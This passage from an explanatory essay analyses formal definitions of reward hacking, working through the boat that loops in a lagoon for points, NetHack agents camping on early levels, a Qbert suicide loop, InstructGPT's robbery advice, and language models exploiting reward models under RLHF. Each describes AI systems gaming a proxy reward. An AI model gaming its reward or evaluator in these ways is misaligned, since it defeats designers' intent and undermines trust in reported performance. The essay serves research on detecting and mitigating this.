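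But it matters more for catalogued cases, because the obvious way to formalize an anecdote is to write down two policies, the exploit and the behavior the designer wanted, and two policies are always on a line. If the true reward ranks the intended behavior higher, the pair of rewards is hackable exactly when the proxy ranks the exploit higher, which is usually already clear from the catalog entry. A two-policy set can still be useful when the comparison is in doubt. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set containing only a reference policy and the best policy for a repaired reward function to prove that the repaired and true rewards are not hackable on that set.

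It's unclear how much Theorem 2 helps in practice. In a later summary, Skalse describes the theorem's proxies as essentially small perturbations of the true reward and doubts that they are very useful. The cleaning robot example is a little more encouraging because its proxy can ignore a whole room, but the robot has only eight policies, with widely spaced returns. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million deterministic policies, and their returns will usually be so close together that a small change to the reward function reverses the order of some of them.

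A proxy can be unhackable on some infinite policy sets that contain no open set and hackable on others, and the paper doesn't fully characterize these sets. Suppose the true reward gives policies A, B and C returns of 3, 2 and 1, and the proxy gives them 3, 1 and 1. This proxy stays unhackable if we add every mixture of B and C, because they all have the same proxy return. It becomes hackable if we add mixtures of A and C. A policy that plays A 30% of the time and C the rest has a return of 1.6 on both rewards, which is higher than B's proxy return but lower than B's true return.

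### Simplification

Designers usually hope that a proxy is a simpler version of what they want, one that ignores some distinctions and gets the rest right. Skalse and colleagues define this too. A proxy is a *simplification* of the true reward on a policy set if three conditions hold:

- whenever the true reward ranks one policy above another, the proxy ranks it at least as high;
- whenever the true reward ties two policies, the proxy ties them too;
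- the proxy ties at least one pair that the true reward separates.

A simplification can give equal value to policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it cannot add new distinctions. Every simplification is unhackable, but the converse is false. Counting rooms simplifies the values [1, 1.5, 2] because it values all rooms equally and never reverses the true ranking of two policies. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1] on the eight deterministic policies, but it is not a simplification because it separates the attic and the kitchen, which the true reward ties. No proxy that adds up room values is a useful simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it would have to give all three rooms the same value, making it equivalent to the true reward, the reverse of it, or trivial.

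Theorem 3 gives a condition for a non-trivial simplification to exist on a finite policy set. We group the policies that have equal true returns and count the independent directions in which visit counts differ within groups, taking all the groups together. A non-trivial simplification exists if this number is at least 2 smaller than the number of independent directions in which visit counts differ across the whole policy set. Roughly speaking, the proxy must preserve every tie in the true reward, so a true reward with many different kinds of tie leaves no freedom to add another.

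The paper's version of the condition counts the visit-count vectors instead of the differences between them. This makes the total for the whole policy set one too high, the same kind of error as in Theorem 2. Read literally, the condition would imply that a set of two differently ranked policies has a non-trivial simplification, but the only possible simplification ties both policies and is therefore trivial.

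The two-state world from the first section can be used to check the corrected condition. Its four deterministic policies differ in two independent directions, so the ranking a reward produces depends on the reward's direction in a plane. Of the 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, 12 are possible. Turning the reward through a full circle produces all 12, with a single tie between each ranking and the next. Each strict ranking therefore has exactly two non-trivial simplifications, one on either side. The example reward, under which "go to 0" and "stay put" tie for last, lies between two strict rankings. Its tie already removes one of the two directions, so it has no non-trivial simplification, and setting any three of the policies equal makes all four equal.

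### Applying the definition to catalogued cases

Whether the proxy in a catalogued case is hackable depends heavily on the policy set. If the set contains all stochastic policies, then by Theorem 1 almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, so the test doesn't separate a notorious case from a harmless one.

For example, the badly measured height reward that taught the Lego arm to flip the brick is hackable over all stochastic policies. The finished reward that Popov and colleagues used to train the successful system is almost certainly hackable too, because it still rewarded grasping and lifting. Using the simplified amounts from earlier, an arm that lifts the brick at step 60 and holds it until step 150 gets 22.5 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. It therefore scores higher than the clumsy stacker on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

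The result would also have been "hackable" before anybody ran either experiment, which is useful because the definition doesn't rely on someone noticing a failure. The NetHack reward for finding the Oracle, for example, was hackable before any agent had exploited it. But a designer who had applied the definition then would have learned only that the reward could be exploited in some way, which was also true of nearly every other reward in use.

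A smaller policy set can make the result more informative. Many entries on the master list come from evolutionary search, where each candidate is one fixed design and there is no randomization between designs. The deterministic candidates are then a natural policy set, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them. The proxy for the sorting program that GenProg repaired is still hackable on this set. A program that outputs an empty list passes every check. A program that sorts nine lists out of ten correctly and leaves the tenth out of order passes fewer checks but does far more of what the designer wanted. This result is more informative than a positive result over all stochastic policies because it doesn't depend on randomization.

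For trained agents, the equivalent would be a set of policies that training could plausibly reach. Few catalog entries contain enough information to construct one. If the researchers kept the versions of the agent saved during training, those could serve as a finite set.

### Limits and weaker versions

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mostly because it is symmetric. It treats the proxy and the true reward interchangeably, although only the proxy is being optimized. Suppose a dishwashing robot could, in principle, solve climate change. Doing so would earn a very low dishwashing reward and a very high true reward, so it forms a misranked pair with washing the dishes. This makes the dishwashing reward hackable under the definition, but the pair is no cause for concern because the robot will never discover a solution to climate change while learning to wash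 dishes.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" explains why some behaviors with a low proxy return and a high true return still matter. If such a behavior is simple, an agent may learn it early in training. The designer sees good results and trusts the proxy, and then further optimization moves the agent away from the good behavior. With the proxy [1, 0, 0], for example, the cleaning robot could start out cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and then learn to clean only the attic. Its proxy return would rise from 0 to 1 while its true return fell from 2 to 1. A robot that starts out cleaning nothing and learns the same final policy increases both returns.

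The symmetry is hard to remove. Counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy return keeps rising gives the original definition again, because any misranked pair is a two-member sequence of this kind. Theorem 1 still applies if the policies must be near-optimal on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead measure harm against a reference policy.

The results assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on what is happening now (a *Markov* reward). If a score depends on what the agent did earlier, the state must record that history. Both assumptions are mostly minor inconveniences for catalogued cases, though dividing a simulated body's positions and speeds into finitely many values makes the set of policies enormous if the division is fine enough.

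The more serious limit is that the definition covers whether hacking is possible, not how likely it is. Skalse and colleagues write that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first half follows from Theorem 1 for any learned reward that isn't equivalent to the true one. The second half is stronger than the theorem supports, because training may never find a misranked pair of policies, or the loss from misranking them may be tiny. They concede elsewhere that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Their more modest practical advice is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy itself before deploying it.

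They suggest two ways to weaken the definition. The *approximate* version ignores a misranked pair unless the true returns differ by more than some tolerance ε. The table compares three proxies for the cleaning robot with true values of [1, 1, 1]. It shows how far the true return can fall while the proxy return rises, over all stochastic policies.

| Proxy | Deterministic policies | All stochastic policies | Largest fall in true return |
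|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0.99] | Unhackable | Hackable | Just under 0.01 |
| [1, 1, 0] | Unhackable | Hackable | Just under 1 |
| [1, 0, 0] | Hackable | Hackable | Just under 2 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the almost perfect proxy passes and the other two fail. This test is much closer to what a designer wants to know, and it would work better on catalogued cases than the original. However, someone has to choose the tolerance ε, which requires knowing the size of the true returns and not just their order. A related option is to measure the distance between two reward functions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance called STARC, which is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

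The *probabilistic* version would count how many policies the proxy misorders. On the eight deterministic policies, [1, 0, 0] reverses only one of the 28 possible pairs, cleaning the attic alone versus cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. That count makes the proxy look nearly harmless, even though cleaning the attic alone already earns the highest possible proxy return, so an agent could easily settle there and leave the other two rooms dirty. A plain count treats all pairs as equally important, so a useful version would have to weight them by how likely training is to encounter each policy. Skalse and colleagues recognize that this requires an assumption about the training process and leave it to future work.

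## Supplying the true reward that a catalog entry leaves out

The 2022 definition compares two reward functions, but a catalog entry usually describes one at most. Someone applying the definition to a real incident has to propose the true reward, and different proposals can lead to different verdicts. The following procedure makes that dependence visible:

1. Write down the environment, the proxy as coded and the policies to compare, including the exploit and whatever the designer presumably hoped for.
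2. Propose a true reward and look for a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.
3. Repeat step 2 with every other true reward that somebody could reasonably defend, and note which of them change the verdict.

### The boat race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016), most humans understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other players. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

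OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems on racing games. The agent it trained on the score found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

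The post also says that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course normally. This claim is more useful for the definition than the 20% figure, since a lead over average players wouldn't rule out an expert who finished the race and scored higher than the looping agent.

Retellings differ slightly on the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues say it was to finish as quickly as possible, and Dharna and colleagues say it was to finish ahead of the other players. Krakovna and colleagues also call the points for hitting targets a shaping reward, which suggests that there was another reward for finishing, but the original post doesn't mention one.

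The table compares four policies on a scale where the average human score is 100. The human players are assumed to have finished the race. An idle boat hits no targets. The policy that circles for a while and then finishes is hypothetical, and so are the finishing times, which are based on an assumed run length of 300 seconds.

| Policy | Proxy: game score | True reward A: finishing | True reward B: seconds left at the finish | True reward C: game score |
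|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish directly | 100 | 1 | 180 | 100 |
| Circle, then finish | 110 | 1 | 60 | 110 |
| Circle | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the true reward is finishing, or finishing fast, the proxy is hackable because it ranks circling above finishing directly. If the true reward is the game score, the two rewards are the same function, so no two policies are misranked and there is no hack.

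The game score is a plausible candidate for the true reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent exploits a loophole, and gaming the specification is even a good sign. Someone who only wanted to know how well an algorithm maximizes a number could count the agent's behavior in the lagoon as a success. OpenAI, however, wanted to measure racing performance, and wrote that it had expected the score to reflect finishing the race.

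The verdict on the boat race is fairly secure, because finishing is better than circling whether the goal was to finish, finish fast or beat the other boats.

The original verdict is the same whether the true reward is for finishing or for finishing fast, but the verdict on a repaired reward could depend on which it is. Suppose OpenAI had added a bonus of 50 points for crossing the line. The four policies would then score 150, 160, 120 and 0. If only finishing matters, the new proxy is unhackable on these four policies, because the only two that finish now score highest. If speed matters too, the proxy is still hackable, because the boat scores more by spending some time in the lagoon before it finishes.

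The environment matters as much as the candidate for the true reward. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. The toy version of the race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* doesn't require choosing a candidate, because its designers wrote the true reward themselves.

### A true reward that condemns any behavior

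For almost any behavior, we can construct a true reward that makes it a hack.

Suppose the proxy ranks policy π above policy π′. Their visit counts must differ, since otherwise their returns would be equal. For each state and action, let

D(s, a) = Fπ′(s, a) − Fπ(s, a),

which is how much more often π′ takes that action in that state. Now let D itself be the true reward. Expected return is the sum of rewards times visit counts, so

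J(π′) − J(π) = Σ D(s, a) × [Fπ′(s, a) − Fπ(s, a)] = Σ D(s, a)².

A sum of squares is positive unless every term is zero, so this true reward ranks π′ above π, the reverse of the proxy's ranking.

In the two-state world from the first section, the best policy was "switch", with a return of 5, and "go to 1" came second with 3. Subtracting the visit counts of "switch" from those of "go to 1" gives 0 for staying in 0, −0.5 for moving from 0 to 1, −1 for moving from 1 to 0 and 1.5 for staying in 1. If these differences are the true reward, "switch" has a return of −1.5 and "go to 1" has a return of 2. The gap of 3.5 is the sum of the squared differences, 0.25 + 1 + 2.25.

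An even simpler true reward is −1 for moving between the states and 0 for staying, which gives "switch" a return of −2 and makes it the worst policy. Skalse and colleagues discuss the opposite construction, in which a suitable reward function makes any desired behavior optimal.

By this argument, any behavior can count as a hack unless the proxy ranks it last or tied for last. If the proxy itself is used as the true reward, no behavior counts as a hack. Nearly any catalogued case can therefore be classified either way under the definition, and choosing between the two classifications requires evidence about what the designers wanted.

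Choosing the true reward after seeing the agent's behavior can make the argument circular. Someone who watches the video of the burning boat and then writes down "−1 for each lap of the lagoon" as the true reward will find that circling is a hack, but the calculation adds nothing to their first reaction. A candidate for the true reward is more convincing if someone could have proposed it before seeing what the agent did.

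We can show that a proxy is hackable without knowing the whole true reward, because hackability requires only one misranked pair of policies. For that pair, we need only good evidence that the designer preferred π′ to π, since some reward function will always express that preference. Showing that a proxy is *unhackable* is much harder, because it requires the designer's ranking of every pair of policies in the set.

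### Stated goals, fixes and demonstrations

A goal that the designers stated before training is probably the best evidence of the true reward, but catalog entries seldom record when they stated it. OpenAI published its account of CoastRunners after the agent had found the lagoon, so hindsight could have influenced the account. However, the earlier decision to put the game in a racing benchmark points to the same goal.

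Designers' later changes can also be evidence of the true reward. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for seeing new screens. The agent left the first room, then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The fix is good evidence that Whidden preferred exploring to staying in one place, which is all that a positive verdict requires. It doesn't reveal much about how Whidden would have ranked two different ways of exploring.

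Demonstrations are another source of the true reward. OpenAI suggests that an agent imitating people would try to complete the course, since the vast majority of people would. But people choose only among the options they know about, so we can't tell from a demonstration whether a player noticed the lagoon and preferred to race or never noticed it.

Sometimes we can ask the designers, although they may not know the answer. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, distinguish specification gaming from *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though its training reward was correct. *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* describes an attempt to decide which of the two occurred when the language model InstructGPT gave advice on robbing a grocery store. Its developers had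 wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless, but had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. When asked how those people would have rated the robbery advice, the developers guessed that some would have scored it high and others low. Even the proxy was uncertain, because it consisted of human judgments that nobody had collected for this kind of answer. One proposed test was to ask how the raters would have reacted to a polite refusal. Like the 2022 definition of hackability, this test compares two policies.

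### The written reward as evidence

The proxy is itself evidence of what the designer wanted, since someone chose it for a reason. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a method. They assume that a designer is more likely to write down a reward function if it leads to good behavior, by the true reward, in the environment the designer had in mind. The probability of a written reward is proportional to

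exp(β × expected true return of the behavior it produces in that environment),

where β says how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then converts this into a probability for each possible true reward, given the one that the designer wrote.

In the boat race, the result depends heavily on the environment the designer pictured. Suppose the designer could have written either the game score or a reward of 1 for finishing. The true reward is either 1 for finishing or the game score, rescaled so that circling is worth 1 and finishing directly is worth 0.83. The two possible true rewards are equally likely beforehand, β is 3, and the agent always follows the best policy for the reward it is given.

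If the designer pictured a course without the lagoon, both written rewards would make the agent finish. They would be equally good choices under either true reward, so the designer's choice of the game score isn't evidence for either one, and the probability of each true reward stays at 50%.

If the designer knew about the lagoon, they could predict that rewarding the game score would make the agent circle. A designer who wanted the boat to finish would then choose the game score with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%, while one who wanted a high score would choose it about 62% of the time. Seeing the designer choose the game score therefore raises the probability that the score was the real aim from 50% to about 93%.

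The same written reward can thus be strong evidence of what the designers wanted or no evidence at all, depending on what they knew when they chose it. This is useful for catalogued incidents, because it's often easier to find out what the designers knew than what they wanted. OpenAI says it discovered the layout of the targets later, so its use of the game score shouldn't count as evidence that the score was the goal.

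Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world. The designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target while preferring dirt to grass, and never considers lava because the training map has none. About 5% of the test map is lava, and a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through it. A robot using the method considers many possible true rewards, including some that penalize lava, and plans for the worst of them. This robot entered the lava less often than the literal one.

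They also built a version that represents reward hacking, by analogy with the boat race. Two sensors give matching readings for every type of terrain in training, just as points and winning can go together when someone designs a reward, but their readings differ in some test cells. The literal robot may head for those cells. The other robot takes into account that the designer might have meant either sensor, so it goes to a target where the readings match.

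The method can only find a true reward among the candidates it starts with, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their model of the designer also leaves out systematic biases. A cautious robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, so the researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes explicit the assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. This assumption seems reasonable for a boat race but less so for a task whose goal the designers are still working out.

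*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as uncertain, but it assumes that once we know the true reward, we learn nothing more about the environment from the proxy. This rules out a designer who adjusts the reward to suit the environment where the agent will act. The assumption may be roughly right for the boat race, since OpenAI used an existing score without knowing about the lagoon.

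### A known goal that is too rare to train on

The dungeon game NetHack has an explicit goal. The player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, which players call ascending. A program can easily detect an ascension, but Dharna and colleagues explain that ascensions are too rare to serve as the only reward, because an agent that never ascends gets no feedback. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the in-game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches deeper levels. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard research version of the game, already expressed doubt that the score would be enough to train agents to win.

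*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that received 631 submissions and ranked them by number of ascensions (wins), then median score, then mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so in practice the median score decided the ranking. Many teams gave up depth for higher scores, and some entries stayed on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. Dharna and colleagues describe high-scoring agents that "camped" on early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

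They write that the agents learned this, but people may have been responsible for some of it. The top three entries overall were hand-written programs. The best entry in the neural network track, which the organizers list among those that seem to have stayed on the first level, used hand-written rules to decide when to explore and when to fight.

Camping counts as a hack relative to a failed descent only if the true reward gives some credit for partial progress. The most obvious true reward is 1 for ascending and 0 for anything else, which gives 0 both to an agent that camps on level 1 and to an agent that dies on level 10. The score may rank the camper higher, but the true reward ties the two agents instead of reversing their order. Under this reward, camping isn't a hack, even though it looks like one.

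The score is still hackable with respect to ascension, but through a different pair of policies. A player can ascend with a score as low as 12,200, and some experts try to keep their scores low while ascending. About one in 20 of the winning program's games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, scored more than 30,000 without coming near an ascension. A policy that did this reliably would get a higher proxy reward than a minimal-score ascension but a lower true reward. Such pairs are unusual, because the average score in a sample of 20,000 human ascensions was 6.98 million. The experts are also better evidence of intent than the CoastRunners players, because keeping the score low takes deliberate effort, so they can't simply have overlooked a way to get more points.

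The exact form of the proxy also matters, because the 2022 definition compares expected (mean) returns, while the competition ranked entries by median score first. Suppose a camper always scores 5,000, and a bolder program scores 1,000 in 60% of games and 30,000 in the rest. The bolder program has a higher mean, 12,600, but a median of only 1,000. The competition would rank the camper first, whereas training an agent to maximize its expected score would favor the bolder program. The competition also assigned characters in rotation, so a team could raise its median by protecting the weak ones, and Hambro and colleagues noticed many strategies that did this.

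They suggest that future competitions could record achievements along the way. Researchers now sometimes report a progress measure alongside the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for example, still uses the change in score as the game's reward, but its main measure of humanlike progress is a separate metric. If such a metric were used as the true reward, it could rank a deep but unsuccessful descent above camping. But it would still be a proxy for ascending, so an agent trained on it might find ways to make progress that don't lead to a win.

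### When the rules allow the exploit

In the Atari game Qbert, the player jumps between cubes to change their color while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to train programs to play it. One program collected some points, then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The program lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat this over and over.

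*Specification Gaming Examples* lists this loop separately from a glitch that another program exploited in the same game. The loop doesn't appear to depend on a glitch. The game awards points when the enemy dies and an extra life for enough points, and the program took advantage of both rules.

If the true reward is the number of levels completed, the loop is a hack whenever it outscores a policy that completes more levels, but there is no hack if the true reward is the score. Unlike in the boat race, the designers' account is fairly good evidence that the score was the true reward. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms by their scores on eight Atari games, and they presented the loop as an interesting solution. They also chose not to end a run at the first death so that programs could learn strategies spanning several lives, as this one did.

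On the other hand, they write that high rewards in some games drew their programs away from "the main game objective", so they recognized a goal other than the score. Qbert's designers presumably wanted players to change the color of the cubes, but it's unclear why their intent should determine the true reward when somebody else chose the score as a training reward.

Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* uses the loop as a quiz question. Students have to decide whether it is specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, a failure of capability, or "it depends", and the workbook gives no answer. Rohin Shah had supplied the same case to the master list, which doesn't mention any doubt about how to classify it. "It depends" seems the best answer, because the loop is gaming if the researchers wanted a program that plays Qbert as people do, but a success if they wanted the highest score.

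### Move 37

Krakovna and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had no objective way to distinguish tricks from welcome novelties such as Move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, says that Go players learn to play this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

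Move 37 differs formally from the lagoon behavior because AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, which is also what its developers wanted. With winning as the true reward, no pair is misranked, so Move 37 can't belong to one. Surprise doesn't distinguish the two cases, since both behaviors surprised the people watching.

If AlphaGo's developers had instead wanted a program that followed established human practice, for instance to teach beginners, then a reward for winning would have been a hackable proxy and Move 37 a good example of the problem. The definition can distinguish Move 37 from the boat circling in the lagoon once someone has supplied the true rewards, but it provides no objective way to choose them. The choice is easy for AlphaGo, because the rules of Go determine who has won and nobody involved seems to have wanted anything other than a program that wins.

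## Testing whether optimization did harm: definitions relative to a reference policy

Under the 2022 definition, almost every imperfect reward is hackable once policies can randomize, even if training on it never does any damage. Laidlaw and colleagues instead proposed testing for damage. Under their test, the result of optimization counts as reward hacking if the agent's true return is lower than that of some ordinary behavior people could have kept, such as human driving. They call this behavior the base policy. Other papers call it the reference policy, and π₀ denotes it in the formulas below.

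Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy to address two difficulties they raise about defining reward hacking: how to tell a reasonable proxy from an unrelated reward, and how low the true return must fall to count as hacking. Some earlier research on robust reinforcement learning handled the first difficulty by assuming that the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than a constant, but in many realistic cases the gap is arbitrarily large in some states.

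### Correlated proxies and hackable proxies

Designers usually picture some range of typical behavior, Laidlaw and colleagues argue, and choose a reward that tracks their goal within that range. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. To make this precise, run the reference policy, note the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R at every step, and weight the steps by the occupancy measure. R̃ is a *correlated proxy* if the two rewards have a positive correlation r:

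r = E₀[(R̃ − J̃(π₀)) × (R − J(π₀))] / (σ̃ × σ) > 0.

E₀ is the average over the reference policy's steps, J̃ and J are the expected returns on the proxy and true rewards, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over those steps. Returns are scaled to equal the average reward per step.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy π₀, J(π) < J(π₀). The proxy is *hackable* if some policy that maximizes proxy return has a lower true return than π₀.

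The boat race shows how a correlation can hold and then fail, here with invented numbers. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step of racing along the course, and the looping boat stops racing when it reaches the lagoon.

| Kind of step | Game points | True reward | Human racers | Looping boat | Better racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing along the course | 2 | 1 | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Stalled or off course | 0 | 0 | 39% | 0% | 19% |
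| Circling in the lagoon | 3 | 0 | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Average points | | | 1.23 | 2.9 | 1.63 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Over the human racers' steps, the correlation between points and true reward is 0.95, because people are nearly always either racing, which scores well on both, or stalled, which scores zero on both. Each of the looping boat's steps earns either 2 points and a true reward of 1, or 3 points and a true reward of 0, so the correlation over its steps is −1. If no other policy earns more points than looping, the game score is a hackable proxy relative to human racers, because looping lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0.1.

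Unlike the 2022 definition, this one is not symmetric. Only the policies that do best on the proxy matter, so the dishwashing robot's unlearnable solution to climate change no longer makes its reward hackable. The reward that led the arm to flip the Lego brick is hackable relative to an operator who can stack, but the finished reward is not, because the best way to earn it is to stack the bricks quickly.

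Both parts of the definition are permissive. The correlation only has to be positive, so a proxy with r = 0.01 qualifies, which is a low bar for "reasonable". Learned rewards can correlate much more strongly. If a learned reward's mean squared error over the reference policy's steps is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9. The threshold doesn't require the proxy return to have risen, so a training run that simply broke down could count as hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* adds the condition that the policy must beat the reference policy on the proxy, which seems a sensible fix.

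### A lower bound on the gain in true reward

Designers can't measure the true return directly, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy return and the distance from the reference policy together limit how far it can fall. For a correlated proxy,

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The left side is the gain in true return, in standard deviations. The right side contains the gain in proxy return, also in standard deviations, minus a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy. The penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence* χ² between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is the average, over π's steps, of the ratio of π's share of time in each state-action pair to π₀'s share, minus 1.

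The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r².
2. Switching from π₀ to π changes the remainder's average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most the square root of that variance times χ².
3. The rest of the proxy's gain must therefore equal r times the gain in true return. Dividing by r gives the bound.

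In the boat example, the better racer gains 0.40 standard deviations on the proxy with a χ² of 0.17. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.29 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.41. For the looping boat, χ² is about 80 because it spends 90% of its time on behavior that takes 1% of the human racers' time. The theorem allows a true loss of up to 1.04 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 1.02.

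This suggests training an agent to maximize the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. It is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximizes this objective has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's.

Optimization can avoid harm without making progress, though. If π does anything that π₀ never does, χ² is infinite, so the theorem guarantees no improvement from a strategy that the reference policy never tries, however good it is. Even when π takes only actions that π₀ also takes, the theorem may not guarantee a gain. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves on the reference policy on both rewards, but the bound never rises above zero.

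Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, adopt the definition and derive a tighter bound. They consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and train the agent against the worst of them. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

For the better racer this guarantees 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.29. For the looping boat it gives the actual fall of 1.02.

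### Penalizing visits instead of actions

Developers of language models already use a penalty of this general kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgments, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the language model close to its earlier version. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action.

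Small changes in action probabilities can substantially change how much time an agent spends in each state. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and can move at any step to a bad state that it can't leave. The reference policy moves with a probability of 1% per step and the new policy with 2%. The KL divergence between their action probabilities in the good state is only about 0.004, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in that state falls from a half to a third. A penalty on the occupancy measure accounts for this shift. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee that a policy with a better penalized score also has a better true return.

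The usual penalty still works fairly well for chatbots, which they attribute to the structure of the task. A chatbot receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a reward. Its actions don't affect which prompts come next, so penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visits. They expect the two penalties to differ as developers train agents over long conversations or with tools.

Chi-squared discourages extremely unusual behavior much more strongly than KL does. The looping boat circles 90 times as often as the human racers. KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.5, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. If the racers circled a hundredth as often, the logarithm would only double, but the chi-squared term would grow a hundredfold.

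### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the penalty in five environments. The traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations come from earlier work by Pan and colleagues, and the gridworld is the tomato-watering task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

- In traffic, the proxy is average speed and the true reward favors short commutes. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
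- In the pandemic simulation, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The reference policy imitates a mix of hand-written and real government strategies.
- In glucose monitoring, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy emphasizes the cost of the insulin, while the true reward measures health risk. The reference policy imitates a controller tuned by the simulator's designers.
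- In the language-model task, the proxy is a small reward model (70 million parameters) and the true reward is a larger one (8 billion). The reference policy is the language model before reinforcement learning.
- In the gridworld, the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The reference policy is an agent trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step.

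The table gives the median true return over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. The visit column shows the better of two versions, one counting states and the other counting state-action pairs. For the language model, the visit penalty is the same as a chi-squared penalty on actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
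|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimizing the proxy alone gives a much lower true return than the reference policy does, so both conditions of the definition hold. This is limited support for the definition, because the researchers chose environments already known for reward hacking and adjusted the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. Like the catalogs, the experiments include only cases of reward hacking, so they don't show whether the definition would correctly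 exclude a flawed reward that works well.

The evidence for the penalty is better. Penalizing visits beat penalizing actions in all four environments where the two differ, by a large margin for glucose. For the language model, the gain in median true reward was small, but training was steadier. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, models trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the original model in 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run, while one run with the KL penalty fell to 12%. However, the larger reward model is an unreliable substitute for a true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

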